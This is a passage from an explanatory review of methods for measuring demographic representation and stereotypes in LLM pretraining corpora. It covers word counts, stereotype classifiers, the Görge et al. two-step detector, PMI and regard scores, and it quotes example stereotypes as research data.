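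*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) measures word associations with TF-IDF, a score that is high for a word that is frequent in one set of documents but rare in documents generally. For religion, it found words typical of dating sites. "Singles" scored 0.110 with "jewish", 0.085 with "buddhist" and 0.079 with "hindu", but only 0.002 with "atheist".

Presumably the crawl contains many near-identical pages advertising singles of one religion or another. This is useful to someone cleaning the corpus, who could filter out such pages. But it reflects what kinds of website Common Crawl collected more than how people write about religion. The scores also don't measure how often the corpus mentions each religion, so they can't be compared with the counts from Small Heap.

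Dodge and colleagues measured the tone of words around two ethnic labels in C4. Of the positive and negative words in paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The difference was 7.5 percentage points across C4 but 4.5 in its *New York Times* articles, and there was no difference in its articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based news network. A corpus with a different mix of publishers could therefore give a different result, even if each publisher's writing stayed the same.

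In the totals behind those percentages, Dodge and colleagues counted 3.4 million such words near "Jewish" and 1.2 million near "Arab", although Arabs far outnumber Jews worldwide. Small Heap also mentions Jews far out of proportion to their share of the world population. The evidence covers only two corpora, but it doesn't depend on a single method or crawl.

### Text written by a group

The gender, religion and race counts so far concern text about people. To estimate how much of a corpus a group wrote, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for a language variety instead of group labels. African American Language has its own grammar, such as "he be driving" for a habitual action. Many but not all African Americans use it, as do some other people. Deas and colleagues ran an existing classifier over 12 open corpora and kept the documents for which this variety was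 the most likely label.

| Corpus | Documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb restricted to educational pages | 0.0009% |

The classifier makes a lot of mistakes. Three native speakers of African American Language read 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it gave at least 0.9, so it was least accurate when its probabilities were highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne.

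For two of the corpora that Deas and colleagues sampled, the reported shares also don't match the counts. For RedPajama-v2, they report 0.18%, but their counts of 684,099 documents in a sample of 176 million give 0.39%. For the main OLMo 2 mixture, they report 0.02%, but the counts give 0.13%. They may have averaged the shares across parts of the sample, which would give small parts too much weight.

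Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language is under-represented compared with the US population. The population is an awkward standard, because people who speak the variety at home may write standard English on a company website. But every estimated share is well under 1%, and the human check suggests that the true figures for C4 are even lower, unless the classifier misses many genuine texts. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe, although the individual percentages are unreliable.

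### How far outsiders can look

Anyone with enough storage can download corpora such as Dolma and FineWeb, but searching trillions of tokens from scratch is slow. Public search tools make searching easier by building an index, which records the documents where each word occurs. Thaler and colleagues used one called What's In My Big Data? to find the occupations they studied. According to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), the tool covers many popular corpora, including Dolma and the Pile, and can count both single terms and terms that occur in the same document.

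Such a tool is enough to compare counts of "he" and "she". Researchers still have to retrieve the text and process it themselves to study anything that depends on the full sentence, so Thaler and colleagues worked with a sample for each occupation.

The index also can't show which text a model had been trained on by a given point in its training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* solved this by searching about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms, batch by batch, in the order OLMo received them. This is possible only if the developer publishes both the data and its order. Access to an index can also lapse. Dodge and colleagues put a searchable index of C4 online in 2021 but promised to keep it running only until the end of that year.

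Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading commercial models. *Dolma* (2024) reviewed what developers had disclosed and found "next to nothing" about the pretraining data of Anthropic's Claude. Meta said that Llama 2's corpus had two trillion tokens and left out data from Meta's own users, but it didn't name the sources. Outsiders therefore can't check the pronoun percentages Meta published or repeat the count with a different word list.

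At the end of 2025, *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) described the exact composition of the data behind ChatGPT and Claude as still undisclosed. Ai2 is an exception. It released the training data for OLMo 3 and a copy of the model after each stage of training, which allowed Gadhia and colleagues to do their count.

Thaler and colleagues argue that closed corpora can reasonably be expected to have biases comparable to Dolma's. This seems right for the general direction of bias, since researchers have found a male surplus almost everywhere they have looked. It is much less safe to assume that particular figures carry over. The share of documents that Deas and colleagues classified as African American Language is more than a hundred times higher in RefinedWeb than in FineWeb-Edu, although both consist entirely of pages from Common Crawl. Developers of closed models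 also filter their data, and outsiders who don't know how they do it can't tell which open corpus the result resembles.

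## How are explicit stereotypes found in single sentences?

A program has to check each sentence for explicit stereotypes, because counting group labels can't reveal them. Researchers have tried small classifiers trained on collections of stereotypes, moderation tools built to catch hate and abuse, and large language models given written instructions.

### Classifiers, moderation tools and prompted models

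A classifier can learn to find explicit stereotypes from sentences that people have labelled. Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023), in *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, combined two datasets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, into 52,751 examples about gender, race, religion and profession. They trained DistilBERT, a small and fast language model, on 80% of these examples to tell stereotypes, anti-stereotypes and unrelated text apart. It reached an average F-score of 0.76 on the other 20%, compared with 0.49 for logistic regression on word frequencies. One model trained on all four attributes also did better than a separate model for each, scoring 0.88 against 0.82 for race, for example.

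These scores measure how well the classifier handles text similar to its training data. Both datasets contain groups of near-identical sentences, and Wu and colleagues don't mention keeping each group together when they split the data. The model may have been trained on one variant and tested on another. Their example of a correct decision is also worrying. The classifier flags "The baby loved the presence of the caring mommy" because of "caring" and "mommy". Those words fit a stereotype, but the sentence is about one baby and one mother, and any large corpus contains many like it.

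In 2024, Theo King and colleagues added stereotypes about nationalities and LGBTQ+ people to this dataset, then used the extended version to train a classifier called ALBERT-V2.

Moderation tools don't need stereotype data. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks text for a list of safety risks, including slurs, hateful sentiments and calls for discrimination. Google's Perspective API, trained on forum comments, gives each text a score from 0 to 1 for "identity attack". Neither tool is meant to find stereotypes. Both are designed to flag "I hate Latinos", which contains no stereotype, but not "Asians are good at math", which is one.

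A prompted language model works from a definition and a few examples, so an analyst can change the definition or add an attribute without training a model. Early attempts had low accuracy. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) cites one study in which GPT-4 recognised stereotypes best, with 65% accuracy, and another in which the best result was 56.7%. A third study found that models did better when they reasoned before answering.

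### Why the standard datasets mislead a detector

The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs datasets test whether a language model assigns higher probabilities to stereotyped sentences. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reproduces a typical StereoSet item, which begins "The Hispanic is usually" and offers three endings: "dirty" (the stereotype), "clean" (the anti-stereotype) and "paper" (unrelated). A model shows bias if it consistently assigns higher probabilities to endings like "dirty" than to endings like "clean". CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences from crowd workers, and the sentences in a pair usually differ only in the group they mention. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* illustrates the format with "The Black man was aggressive" and "The White man was aggressive".

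For that purpose, the alternative sentence only has to provide a contrast. In training a detector, however, it serves as a poor example of text without a stereotype. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid point out that people are unlikely to write anti-stereotypes in ordinary text. StereoSet's "Muslims are peaceful and respect women" also generalises about a group just as much as the stereotype it opposes. From such pairs a classifier can learn which traits go with which groups, but not how to distinguish a generalisation from a plain mention of a group. Shejole and Bhattacharyya likewise find that the datasets lack neutral sentences that name a group, such as a definition of "white" as a racial term. Most sentences with a group label in a corpus are probably neutral.

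Many of the supposed stereotypes are doubtful too. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues listed faults in both datasets in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. Some items describe something true, some contain abuse but no stereotype, and some fail to express the intended stereotype. Others concern an irrelevant aspect of the group, express nothing meaningful, or don't account for which group holds more power. Görge and colleagues had two people check part of StereoSet for these six faults and removed an item only if both objected. This still removed 99 of 336 single-sentence items (29%) and 65 of 156 two-sentence items (42%).

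Some faults are bad writing. One StereoSet item is meant to express a stereotype about film producers, but its sentence, "The creepy people are usually in the movie business", doesn't mention producers. Shejole and Bhattacharyya rewrote it as "Producers are usually creepy in their interaction with coworkers."

Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid excluded the known faulty sentences from CrowS-Pairs before sampling stereotypes from it, but their sample still includes "African Americans are marginalized in the film industry" and "Blacks finally can vote for change". Neither sentence attributes a trait to Black people. A classifier trained on such examples may learn to flag writing about racism as stereotyping.

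### Stereotypes as a matter of wording

Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid started instead from the social categories and stereotypes communication (SCSC) framework. Beukeboom and Burgers (2019), in *How stereotypes are shared through language*, built this framework from a review of research on how people pass stereotypes on. The framework distinguishes three parts of a shared view of a group: the stereotype's content, meaning the traits and behaviour that people expect; how far people see the group as a single unit, which psychologists call entitativity; and essentialism, the belief that the group's traits are fixed.

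Wording affects how much a group seems like a unit, which traits people associate with it, and how lasting those traits seem. "Women can't drive in the rain" makes women sound more like a unit than "She is female and can't drive in the rain", which uses an adjective to describe one person. A word such as "feminists" or "ladies" already suggests some traits. Adjectives and verbs of state suggest a lasting quality ("she is aggressive"), while verbs of action describe an event ("she kicks him"). Speakers also tend to explain behaviour that surprises them and leave expected behaviour unexplained.

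The framework also ranks information by how general it is, from a single act by one person, to a lasting trait of one person, to a lasting trait of a whole group. People form stereotypes partly from many reports of single acts, but they mostly pass them on as lasting traits of a whole group. Beukeboom's *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* also treats generalisation across individuals, situations and time as a central mechanism. "Women can't drive in the rain" generalises in all these ways, since it covers every woman and every rainy day.

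A detector based on wording can be built with less knowledge of what a particular society believes, but it can't distinguish a stereotype from an anti-stereotype such as "Football players are weak". This hardly matters for a corpus if people seldom write anti-stereotypes.

### The two-step method

Görge and colleagues turned this approach into a filter for training text. The filter first detects possible stereotypes, then rates how strongly the wording conveys them.

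The detection step covers every sentence that contains a word from the word lists. For the full run on Small Heap, they left out sentences longer than 47 tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, receives the sentence, the one before it, a definition of a stereotype and some worked examples. It then answers six questions:

1. Does the sentence contain a label for a group defined by gender, race, age or religion?
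2. What is the full label?
3. Does the sentence reflect beliefs and expectations about that label, or facts and true descriptions?
4. What information does the sentence give about the label?
5. Does this information concern probable behaviour, features or traits of the group?
6. Given these answers, does the sentence contain a stereotype?

At this stage, Görge and colleagues would rather flag too much than miss a stereotype. The third question seems weakest, because a small model often can't determine whether a statement is true. One of the worked examples is also debatable. The sample answer labels as a stereotype a statement about women who stay in science and have to fight harder than their male peers just to do their work. Many readers would call it a claim about discrimination, and the example may lead Qwen to flag similar claims.

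The scoring step uses a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, but only on the flagged sentences, about one in 15 of those with a group label. Llama records a set of linguistic indicators for each sentence instead of classifying it as a stereotype or not. Most of the indicators are features of wording that a person could check. The table applies them to the example from the framework and to an invented sentence about a single mistake by one woman.

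| Indicator | "Women can't drive in the rain" | "She hit the kerb in the rain last night" |
|---|---|---|
| Group label | "women" | "she" |
| Target | General | Specific |
| Extent of the label | Whole group | Individual |
| Connotation of the label | Neutral | Neutral |
| Grammatical form of the label | Noun | Other (pronoun) |
| Behaviour or trait | Lasting trait | Single act |
| Wording of the content | Abstract | Concrete |
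| Sentiment of the content | Negative | Negative |

A linear regression combines the indicators into a strength score:

score = b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + … + bₙAₙ.

Each A is 1 if the sentence has a particular value of an indicator, such as "the label is a noun", and 0 if not. A regression fits the weights b to human ratings that Yang Liu published in 2024 for sentences from CrowS-Pairs. Liu's raters repeatedly compared four stereotypes at a time, and a ranking method converted their choices into one number per sentence. A sentence without a group label scores 0.

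Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid list the scores of 29 sentences from the first version of the method, so readers can work out the effect of each indicator by comparing sentences that differ in only one. "Women don't know how to drive" has the same indicators as "Women can't drive in the rain" and scores 0.629. A sentence with the same indicators as the kerb example scores 0.514, which is 0.115 lower. The general label accounts for 0.060 of the difference, the lasting trait and abstract wording for 0.039, and the noun for 0.016.

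In the later version, Görge and colleagues stretch the scores to run from 0 to 1. With 0.35 as the bottom of the old range and 0.70 as the top, the sentence about women goes from 0.629 to about 0.80, and the one about the kerb goes from 0.514 to about 0.47. Görge and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.63 and 0.69, so the program would delete the sentence about women and keep the one about the kerb. The current scores will differ somewhat from these, because the researchers fitted new weights when they added sentiment. The kerb sentence should not reach the scoring step anyway, since Qwen ought to classify it as a report of an event.

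### How reliable are the indicators and the score?

To test the indicators, two people coded 100 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs by hand and agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.96). Averaged over the nine indicators of the first version, Llama 3.3 70B matched their final answers 81% of the time and GPT-4 83%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 67%, so the scoring step needs a large model. Newer models would probably do better than all three.

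Accuracy varied widely between indicators. Llama 3.3 70B was 94.5% accurate at detecting whether there was a group label and 90.1% accurate on the label's grammatical form, but only 71.4% accurate on whether the wording was abstract or concrete. GPT-4 did worse on this last indicator, at 67.0%, although the two human coders almost always agreed about it. Llama's accuracy on the label's connotation was 74.7%, but its F-score for negative labels was just 20%. Nearly all the labels were neutral, and the tone of the whole sentence often affected the models' answers.

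Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid report that the regression missed the human ratings by 0.05 on average. Scores can run from 0 to 1, but the ratings mostly lie between 0.35 and 0.70, so the error is about a seventh of the range in use. With Llama's indicators on 483 new sentences, the error was 0.07, or a fifth of that range. For the 29 printed sentences, the score is off by 0.077 on average, while a program that gave every sentence a score of 0.59 would be off by 0.088. Some of these sentences illustrate disagreement, so they may make the score look worse than it is. Still, the wording explains only a modest part of how strong people find a stereotype.

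The score doesn't account for the meaning of the sentence. "Men get hungry when they work hard" and "African-Americans aren't smart enough to be scientists" both score 0.629, while human raters gave them 0.488 and 0.671. The sentiment indicator in the later version is meant to reduce this problem. The human ratings are also imperfect. Raters gave "All Black people are thugs, you shouldn't trust them" a lower score than "Blacks don't get into nature very much".

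The first version gave a sentence a lower score if it contained an explanation, in line with the theory that expected behaviour needs no explanation. As a result, a sentence claiming that Asians can't drive because of the shape of their eyes scored lower than the one about hungry men. The later version dropped this indicator.

Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid also say that the fitted weights agree completely with the framework, which they take as strong confirmation of their approach. However, they had first removed signal words such as "always", whose weight went in the opposite direction to the one the framework predicts. They may have been right to remove them, since their data contained few signal words, but doing so makes the agreement among the remaining indicators weaker evidence for the approach.

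A more basic problem is that the regression was trained and tested only on stereotypes. Görge and colleagues enlarged the sample from 98 sentences to 142, all taken from the stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs. The regression therefore learned to tell strongly worded stereotypes from weakly worded ones. The filter also uses it to remove false alarms from the detection step, but the training data contains no examples of these.

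### Results on StereoSet and on real text

Görge and colleagues compared their method with ALBERT-V2, Llama Guard 3 and Perspective API on two sets of sentences. One was the cleaned part of StereoSet, with 237 items. The other was 134 sentences from Small Heap, which people had labelled as very, somewhat or not stereotyping.

The published recall and precision for the Small Heap sentences are macro-averages: the researchers calculated each figure separately for stereotypes and for other sentences, then took the mean. The two-step method's precision of 71.3% is therefore not the share of flagged sentences that were stereotypes. The table gives reconstructed counts, which reproduce every published figure for the 134 sentences. These counts imply 30 stereotypes, although the description of the labels gives 31.

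| Detector | Accuracy on StereoSet | Accuracy on Small Heap | Stereotypes found (of 30) | False alarms (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection step only | 93.4% | 68.7% | 26 | 38 |
| Detection and scoring | 93.1% | 79.9% | 18 | 15 |
| ALBERT-V2 | 93.4% | 58.2% | 23 | 49 |
| Perspective API | 83.7% | 67.2% | 24 | 38 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.5% | 68.7% | 8 | 20 |
| Flagging nothing | – | 77.6% | 0 | 0 |

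The high scores on StereoSet are weak evidence. Görge and colleagues removed the anti-stereotypes, so the remaining sentences without a stereotype must mostly be unrelated ones such as "The Hispanic is usually paper". A program can reject those because they make no sense. ALBERT-V2 also had an advantage because its training data included StereoSet. It is also unclear what the test contained, since the main text describes two-sentence items while the appendix lists 237 single-sentence items. None of the published percentages corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 237.

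On real text, every detector except the two-step method was less accurate than a program that never flags anything. The two-step method classified 107 sentences correctly, compared with 104 for that program. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that finds no stereotypes can still score well. Llama Guard and the detection step were equally accurate, but Llama Guard found 8 stereotypes and the detection step found 26.

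Adding the scoring step removed 23 of the 38 false alarms but also lost 8 of the 26 stereotypes. As a result, 55% of the sentences the full method flagged were stereotypes, up from 41% for the detection step alone. The full method found 18 of the 30 stereotypes in the sample, but with so few examples, the share it finds could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Although Perspective API was built for a different purpose, it found almost as many stereotypes as the detection step, with the same number of false alarms. It needed a low threshold of 0.30, probably because many of the stereotypes were not hostile.

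Görge and colleagues chose the thresholds for both Perspective API and their own method on the same 134 sentences they used to compare them. A threshold that scores best on a small sample does so partly by luck, so both tools would probably do a little worse on new text. To check their choice, they had people label another 150 sentences, all about age and all flagged by the detection step. The best threshold on these was 0.63, close to the original 0.69, but performance was worse, with a macro-averaged F-score of 60.1%. With no easy cases in this sample, the scoring step was only moderately good at separating stereotypes from false alarms.

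How Görge and colleagues selected the 134 sentences also affects the results. Stereotypes are so rare in Small Heap that a small random sample would have contained almost none. They therefore ran 10,000 random sentences through four models: ALBERT-V2, Llama Guard, and Qwen and Llama 3.3 with an early version of the detection prompt. They took 30 sentences that no model had flagged, 30 each that one, two or three models had flagged, and the only 20 that all four had flagged. They then discarded six unusable sentences, which left 134.

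This is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but the sample is very different from the corpus. About four fifths of its sentences had been flagged by at least one model. The two-step method raised false alarms on 14% of the non-stereotypes in the sample, but it flagged only 2.8% of the sentences with a group label in all of Small Heap, so its false-alarm rate there must be much lower. The selection may also have been unfair to some detectors. If a model often flags ordinary sentences that no other model flags, it adds many single-flag cases to the sample, and these count against it. The selection did not use Perspective API.

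### How a rare target produces false alarms

For the full corpus, Görge and colleagues set the threshold at 0.626. Small Heap has 555,767 sentences that mention a group by gender, age or religion. The detection step flagged 36,681 of them (6.6%), and 15,645 (2.8%) also scored above the threshold. How many of these are stereotypes depends mainly on how common stereotypes are, which nobody has measured.

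Suppose that 1% of the sentences are stereotypes and that the program finds 60% of them, as it did in the sample of 134. For every 100,000 sentences, the calculation is:

- stereotypes in the text: 1% of 100,000 = 1,000
- stereotypes found: 60% of 1,000 = 600
- sentences flagged: 2.8% of 100,000 = 2,800
- false alarms: 2,800 − 600 = 2,200

Almost four out of five flags would be wrong, even though the program would correctly pass about 98% of the ordinary sentences. In Small Heap, roughly 12,300 of the 15,645 flagged sentences would be false alarms. There are so many ordinary sentences that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are stereotypes to find.

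The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the assumed share of sentences that are stereotypes. If 3% of the sentences are stereotypes, 64% of the flags are correct, but if only 0.3% are, 6% of the flags are correct. The true share of stereotypes may well be low, since all four models agreed on only 20 of 10,000 sentences. However, Llama Guard misses most stereotypes, which makes such agreement rare. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of the 15,645 flagged sentences would give a much better estimate of how many flags are correct than any calculation.

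Görge and colleagues acknowledge the high false-alarm rate but consider it acceptable for now, because a filter that removes too many sentences can still remove stereotypes. That is reasonable for filtering if the lost text doesn't matter much, but not for measurement. An analyst can't report that 2.8% of these sentences are stereotypes, or that one corpus contains more of them than another, without first checking how many flags are wrong in each corpus.

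### Quoted and negated stereotypes

A historian quoting Nazi propaganda may use the same words as a propagandist. Görge and colleagues count quoted stereotypes as stereotypes, because a quotation can also spread or confirm the belief. Their examples of correct detections include a translated antisemitic remark about noses (scored 0.99) and a sentence that discusses the stereotype of the Italian mother cooking pasta as a common view of its time and place (0.72).

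The argument is partly convincing for language models, because they learn from the words in a quotation as well as from the comment around it. But text that explains or criticises stereotypes has to mention them. Deleting such text sentence by sentence can remove the criticism along with the quotation, or leave the criticism without the statement it refers to. Developers who prefer to keep quotations would have to count these detections as false alarms. The accuracy figures above apply only under the stricter rule.

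Other results would be mistakes under any rule. One flagged sentence reports that a woman described a group as including "racist, sexist, homophobic" people. It scores 0.99, as high as the antisemitic remark, presumably because of its strongly negative wording. "He's a muslim somali immigrant" scores 0.723, although it only describes who a man is. A sentence summarising a psychological study of women's relationships scores 0.72, but the third question in the detection step should have exempted it as factual information.

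Negation causes similar problems. "It is a myth that women can't drive in the rain" contains a general label and a lasting negative trait, so a model that extracts the label and the information about it can easily miss the word "myth". Görge and colleagues list negated stereotypes among the method's known failures.

According to the SCSC framework, a negation can itself convey a stereotype, which makes the problem harder. Calling a colleague "not stupid" instead of "clever" suggests that stupidity was expected. Irony can have the same effect. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid left both out of their indicators to keep the coding objective. This helps explain the high agreement between their coders, but it also means that the score doesn't distinguish denials from assertions.

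### Newer detectors

Recent work has mostly tried to improve the training data. For their StereoDetect dataset, Shejole and Bhattacharyya corrected sentences from StereoSet and added material about LGBTQ+ people from WinoQueer. They also added 1,831 neutral sentences that name a group, using facts from Wikipedia, such as the average income in an occupation, and false statements written by GPT-4o. These sentences at least give a classifier examples in which a group is named but not stereotyped.

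The dataset has 9,112 sentences in five classes of similar size, so about a fifth are stereotypes. This balance is convenient for training, but a good test score won't show what share of flagged sentences are actually stereotypes in a corpus where stereotypes are far rarer. Language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters often misclassified the dataset's anti-stereotypes as stereotypes or neutral statements. For corpus work, that error matters less than confusing stereotypes with facts.

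Shejole and Bhattacharyya also propose that a detector should first identify the group in a sentence and give no answer if its training data don't cover that group. They reason that a classifier can detect overgeneralisation about an unfamiliar group but can't determine whether society shares the belief. This precaution is useful when analysing a corpus, because an analyst may otherwise take a lack of detected stereotypes about a small group as evidence that the text contains none.

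*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) extends an existing stereotype dataset with paraphrases and alternative attributes. It was made to evaluate language models, but paraphrases would also be a good test for detectors. A detector that flags "Women can't drive in the rain" but misses "When it rains, no woman should be behind the wheel" has learned to recognize particular wording rather than the belief it expresses.

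Researchers can also add a group that the standard datasets neglect. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) trains four small language models on an extended dataset and combines three by a weighted vote. The system labels each sentence as neutral or as containing a stereotype about gender, a profession or Down syndrome, and gives a confidence score. It leaves any correction to the user, which is practical for the short descriptions of fictional people that it checks, but a web corpus is too large to review that way.

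The group associated with a sentence can influence how a prompted model judges it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) collected more than four million judgements from 19 models. Eighteen rated texts with names associated with Black people as more aggressive. All 19 rated the same sentence as angrier when it was written in African American English.

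Görge and colleagues try to prevent such effects by using Llama to assess wording and the regression to produce the overall assessment. This should work for an indicator such as grammatical form, which leaves little room for prejudice. Sentiment is more like the ratings that Törnberg studied. When Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid first considered adding it, they warned that it went beyond purely linguistic assessment and could introduce model bias. An analyst can test for this bias by replacing only the group label in a sample of sentences, for example "Muslims" with "Christians", and checking whether the recorded sentiment changes.

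## How are stereotypes found that no single sentence states?

A village newsletter might contain 100 sentences, of which ten mention a Polish resident, 40 mention a Dutch resident and 50 mention neither. All ten Polish sentences resemble "The Polish plumber fixed the boiler at the school". The word "plumber" also appears in four of the Dutch sentences and six of the others. Every Polish person in the newsletter is a plumber, but no sentence makes a claim about Poles in general, so a detector that checks one sentence at a time would rightly pass all 100.

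An analyst can measure this implicit stereotype by counting which words occur together. "Plumber" occurs in 100% of the Polish sentences and 10% of the Dutch ones, so the co-occurrence ratio is 10. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the number of shared sentences with the number that chance would produce:

PMI(word, group) = log [ p(word and group) / (p(word) × p(group)) ].

"Plumber" is in 20% of all sentences and "Polish" in 10%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 2% of sentences, but they appear together in 10%. That is five times as often as chance would predict, so their PMI is log 5, or 1.61 with natural logarithms. A PMI of 0 means no association. "Plumber" and "Dutch" appear together half as often as chance would predict, so their PMI is log 0.5, or −0.69.

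*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) subtracts one group's PMI from another's to get a bias score. The word's overall frequency cancels out, so the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the word's chances of occurring near each group's words. In the newsletter, the score is 1.61 − (−0.69) = 2.30, the logarithm of 10. In a 2014 copy of the English Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, so it was 3.7 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one.

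This ratio corrects for the larger number of male words in the text. In a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, the same eight male words occur about three times as often as the eight female ones. If the balance was similar in 2014, "nurse" occurred only about 1.3 times as often near female words as near male ones. Thaler and colleagues' occupation counts don't make this correction, so a general surplus of male words makes all their occupations look more male. Uncorrected figures are also useful, but they don't separate the association from unequal representation.

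### Rare words and repeated pages

PMI is unreliable for rare words. If "trombone" occurs only once in the newsletter, in a sentence containing "Polish", its PMI with "Polish" is log 10, or 2.30, higher than that of "plumber". *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) therefore includes only words that occur at least three times with a group label. The study compares human-written and model-written versions of a dataset of sentence pairs. In both, words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity.

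A confidence interval is more informative than a fixed minimum. Valentini and colleagues show that, when the word is rare compared with the rest of the text around the group labels, the standard error of their score is roughly

√(1/f₁ + 1/f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times the word occurs near each group's labels. Suppose that two groups have equally many mentions, and a word occurs 12 times near one group's labels and 4 times near the other's. The ratio is 3, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.97 to 9.3, so there may be no association at all. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 2.1 and 4.3.

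The formula treats every co-occurrence as separate evidence, which is often wrong for web text. FineWeb's dating pages, for example, would give "singles" and "Jewish" a very narrow interval even if only a few people wrote the text. Removing near-duplicates first, or counting each website once, would help.

An analyst can also summarise a whole corpus in one number, mutual information, which is the average PMI over all pairs of group labels and trait words, weighted by how often each pair occurs. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* calculates a value of 0.33 for BiasNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs. The strongest pairs include "european" with "kind" and "adult" with "confident", so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the text is hostile to anyone. The list of pairs is more useful than the single value for finding stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou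 and colleagues, 2026) uses PMI for individual test sentences to compare a corpus with the models trained on it.

### Adding regard to the counts

In a real corpus, the words most strongly associated with a group are often obvious ones. Udagawa and colleagues first score each word by how much likelier it is beside one group's label than beside the labels of the groups in the same class, such as race or ethnicity:

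frequency ratio = p(word | group) / the average of p(word | group) over all groups in the class.

For the newsletter, this gives 1 / 0.55, or 1.8. The average includes the group itself, so with two groups the ratio can never exceed 2. For "Arab", the highest-scoring words in the sample of web text included "palestinian", "israeli", "syrian", "lebanon", "iraq" and "egypt". Articles about Arabs name the places where many Arabs live more often than articles about Black or Asian people do, so the association is real but isn't evidence of a stereotype.

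Their second score therefore adds regard, which is whether a text portrays a group positively, neutrally or negatively. Regard differs from sentiment, which is the emotional tone of the words. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives the example "The man worked as a pimp", which sentiment tools often rate as neutral but a regard classifier rates as negative because of the stigma attached to the job. "The Arab surgeon saved dozens of people wounded in the bombing" contains grim words, such as "wounded" and "bombing", but portrays the surgeon positively.

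For each kind of regard, the second score is the smaller of two ratios:

score = min( frequency ratio, p(regard | word, group) / the average of p(regard | word, group) over the three kinds of regard ).

The three probabilities add up to 1, so their average is one third. The regard ratio is therefore three times the share of sentences with that regard. The table uses invented figures for the label "Arab" to show how the score for negative regard works.

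| Word | Frequency ratio | Sentences with negative regard | Regard ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "palestinian" | 3.5 | 15% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "terrorist" | 2.5 | 65% | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| "scum" | 1.0 | 90% | 2.70 | 1.00 |

"Palestinian" scores low because most of the sentences containing it are neutral. "Scum" nearly always appears with negative regard, but it also scores low because people in this example use it equally often for every group. Only "terrorist" is high on both ratios. The score is the smaller of the two ratios, so a word scores high only if it is both strongly associated with a group and used in hostile text.

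In the results, the negative-regard words for "Arab" included "terrorist", "bomb", "destruction" and "attacks", and the positive-regard words included "generosity", "hospitality" and "poets". These are much closer to familiar stereotypes. The lists are still noisy. The first positive word for "Arab" is "idol", presumably from the television singing contest *Arab Idol*, and "mars" and "astronaut" probably come from news about space missions. A comparison with SeeGULL, a published collection of commonly held stereotypes, gives better evidence than a few striking words. Udagawa and colleagues report that the combined score recovers more of the stereotypes in it.

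The fixed average of one third is a weakness because a word reaches a regard ratio of 1 only if a third of its sentences have negative regard, which is far above the usual rate. A word that tripled the negative share from 5% to 15% would still score at most 0.45. Dividing by the group's own overall share of negative sentences would make such words easier to find.

### How the classifier works

The standard regard classifier dates from 2019 and was trained on template sentences such as "XYZ was regarded as ...", so it handles ordinary web text poorly. Udagawa and colleagues trained a new one. They used 50,000 sentences from Common Crawl for each keyword, after the disambiguation step had removed uses that didn't refer to people. Mixtral-8x7B, a large language model, labelled the regard in each sentence, and the team trained the much smaller RoBERTa on those labels.

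RoBERTa reached an F-score of 0.91 as a micro-average, which counts every sentence equally, and 0.82 as a macro-average, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The gap suggests that RoBERTa does worse on the less common kinds of regard, probably positive and negative, which matter most for finding stereotypes. The team checked the test labels with Mixtral-8x7B and its larger version, so the scores mainly measure how closely RoBERTa's labels match Mixtral's. If Mixtral rates some groups more harshly than others, RoBERTa probably will too. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting judgements from a varied group of people or models.

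The main analysis used sentences of about 16 to 128 tokens from a sample of more than three million English Common Crawl documents, with up to 100,000 sentences for each keyword. In the race and ethnicity class, white people had the highest share of negative regard, at more than 20%. The words that contributed to this included "supremacist", "racists", "mob" and "murdered".

### Capping negative regard at 1%

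Udagawa and colleagues argue that a fair corpus should have a similar balance of regard for every group. They randomly deleted sentences with negative regard until such sentences made up at most 1% of the sentences for each keyword, then measured how likely certain words still were to appear beside each label.

| Word | Group label | Probability afterwards, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
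| "supremacist" | "white" | 19% |
| "racists" | "white" | 18% |
| "terrorist" | "Arab" | 46% |
| "assaults" | "Arab" | 26% |
| "generosity", "hospitality" | "Arab" | up to 112% |

If 20 of every 100 sentences labelling someone as white are negative, the program has to delete about 96% of the negative sentences to meet the cap, which is 19% of all the sentences with the label.

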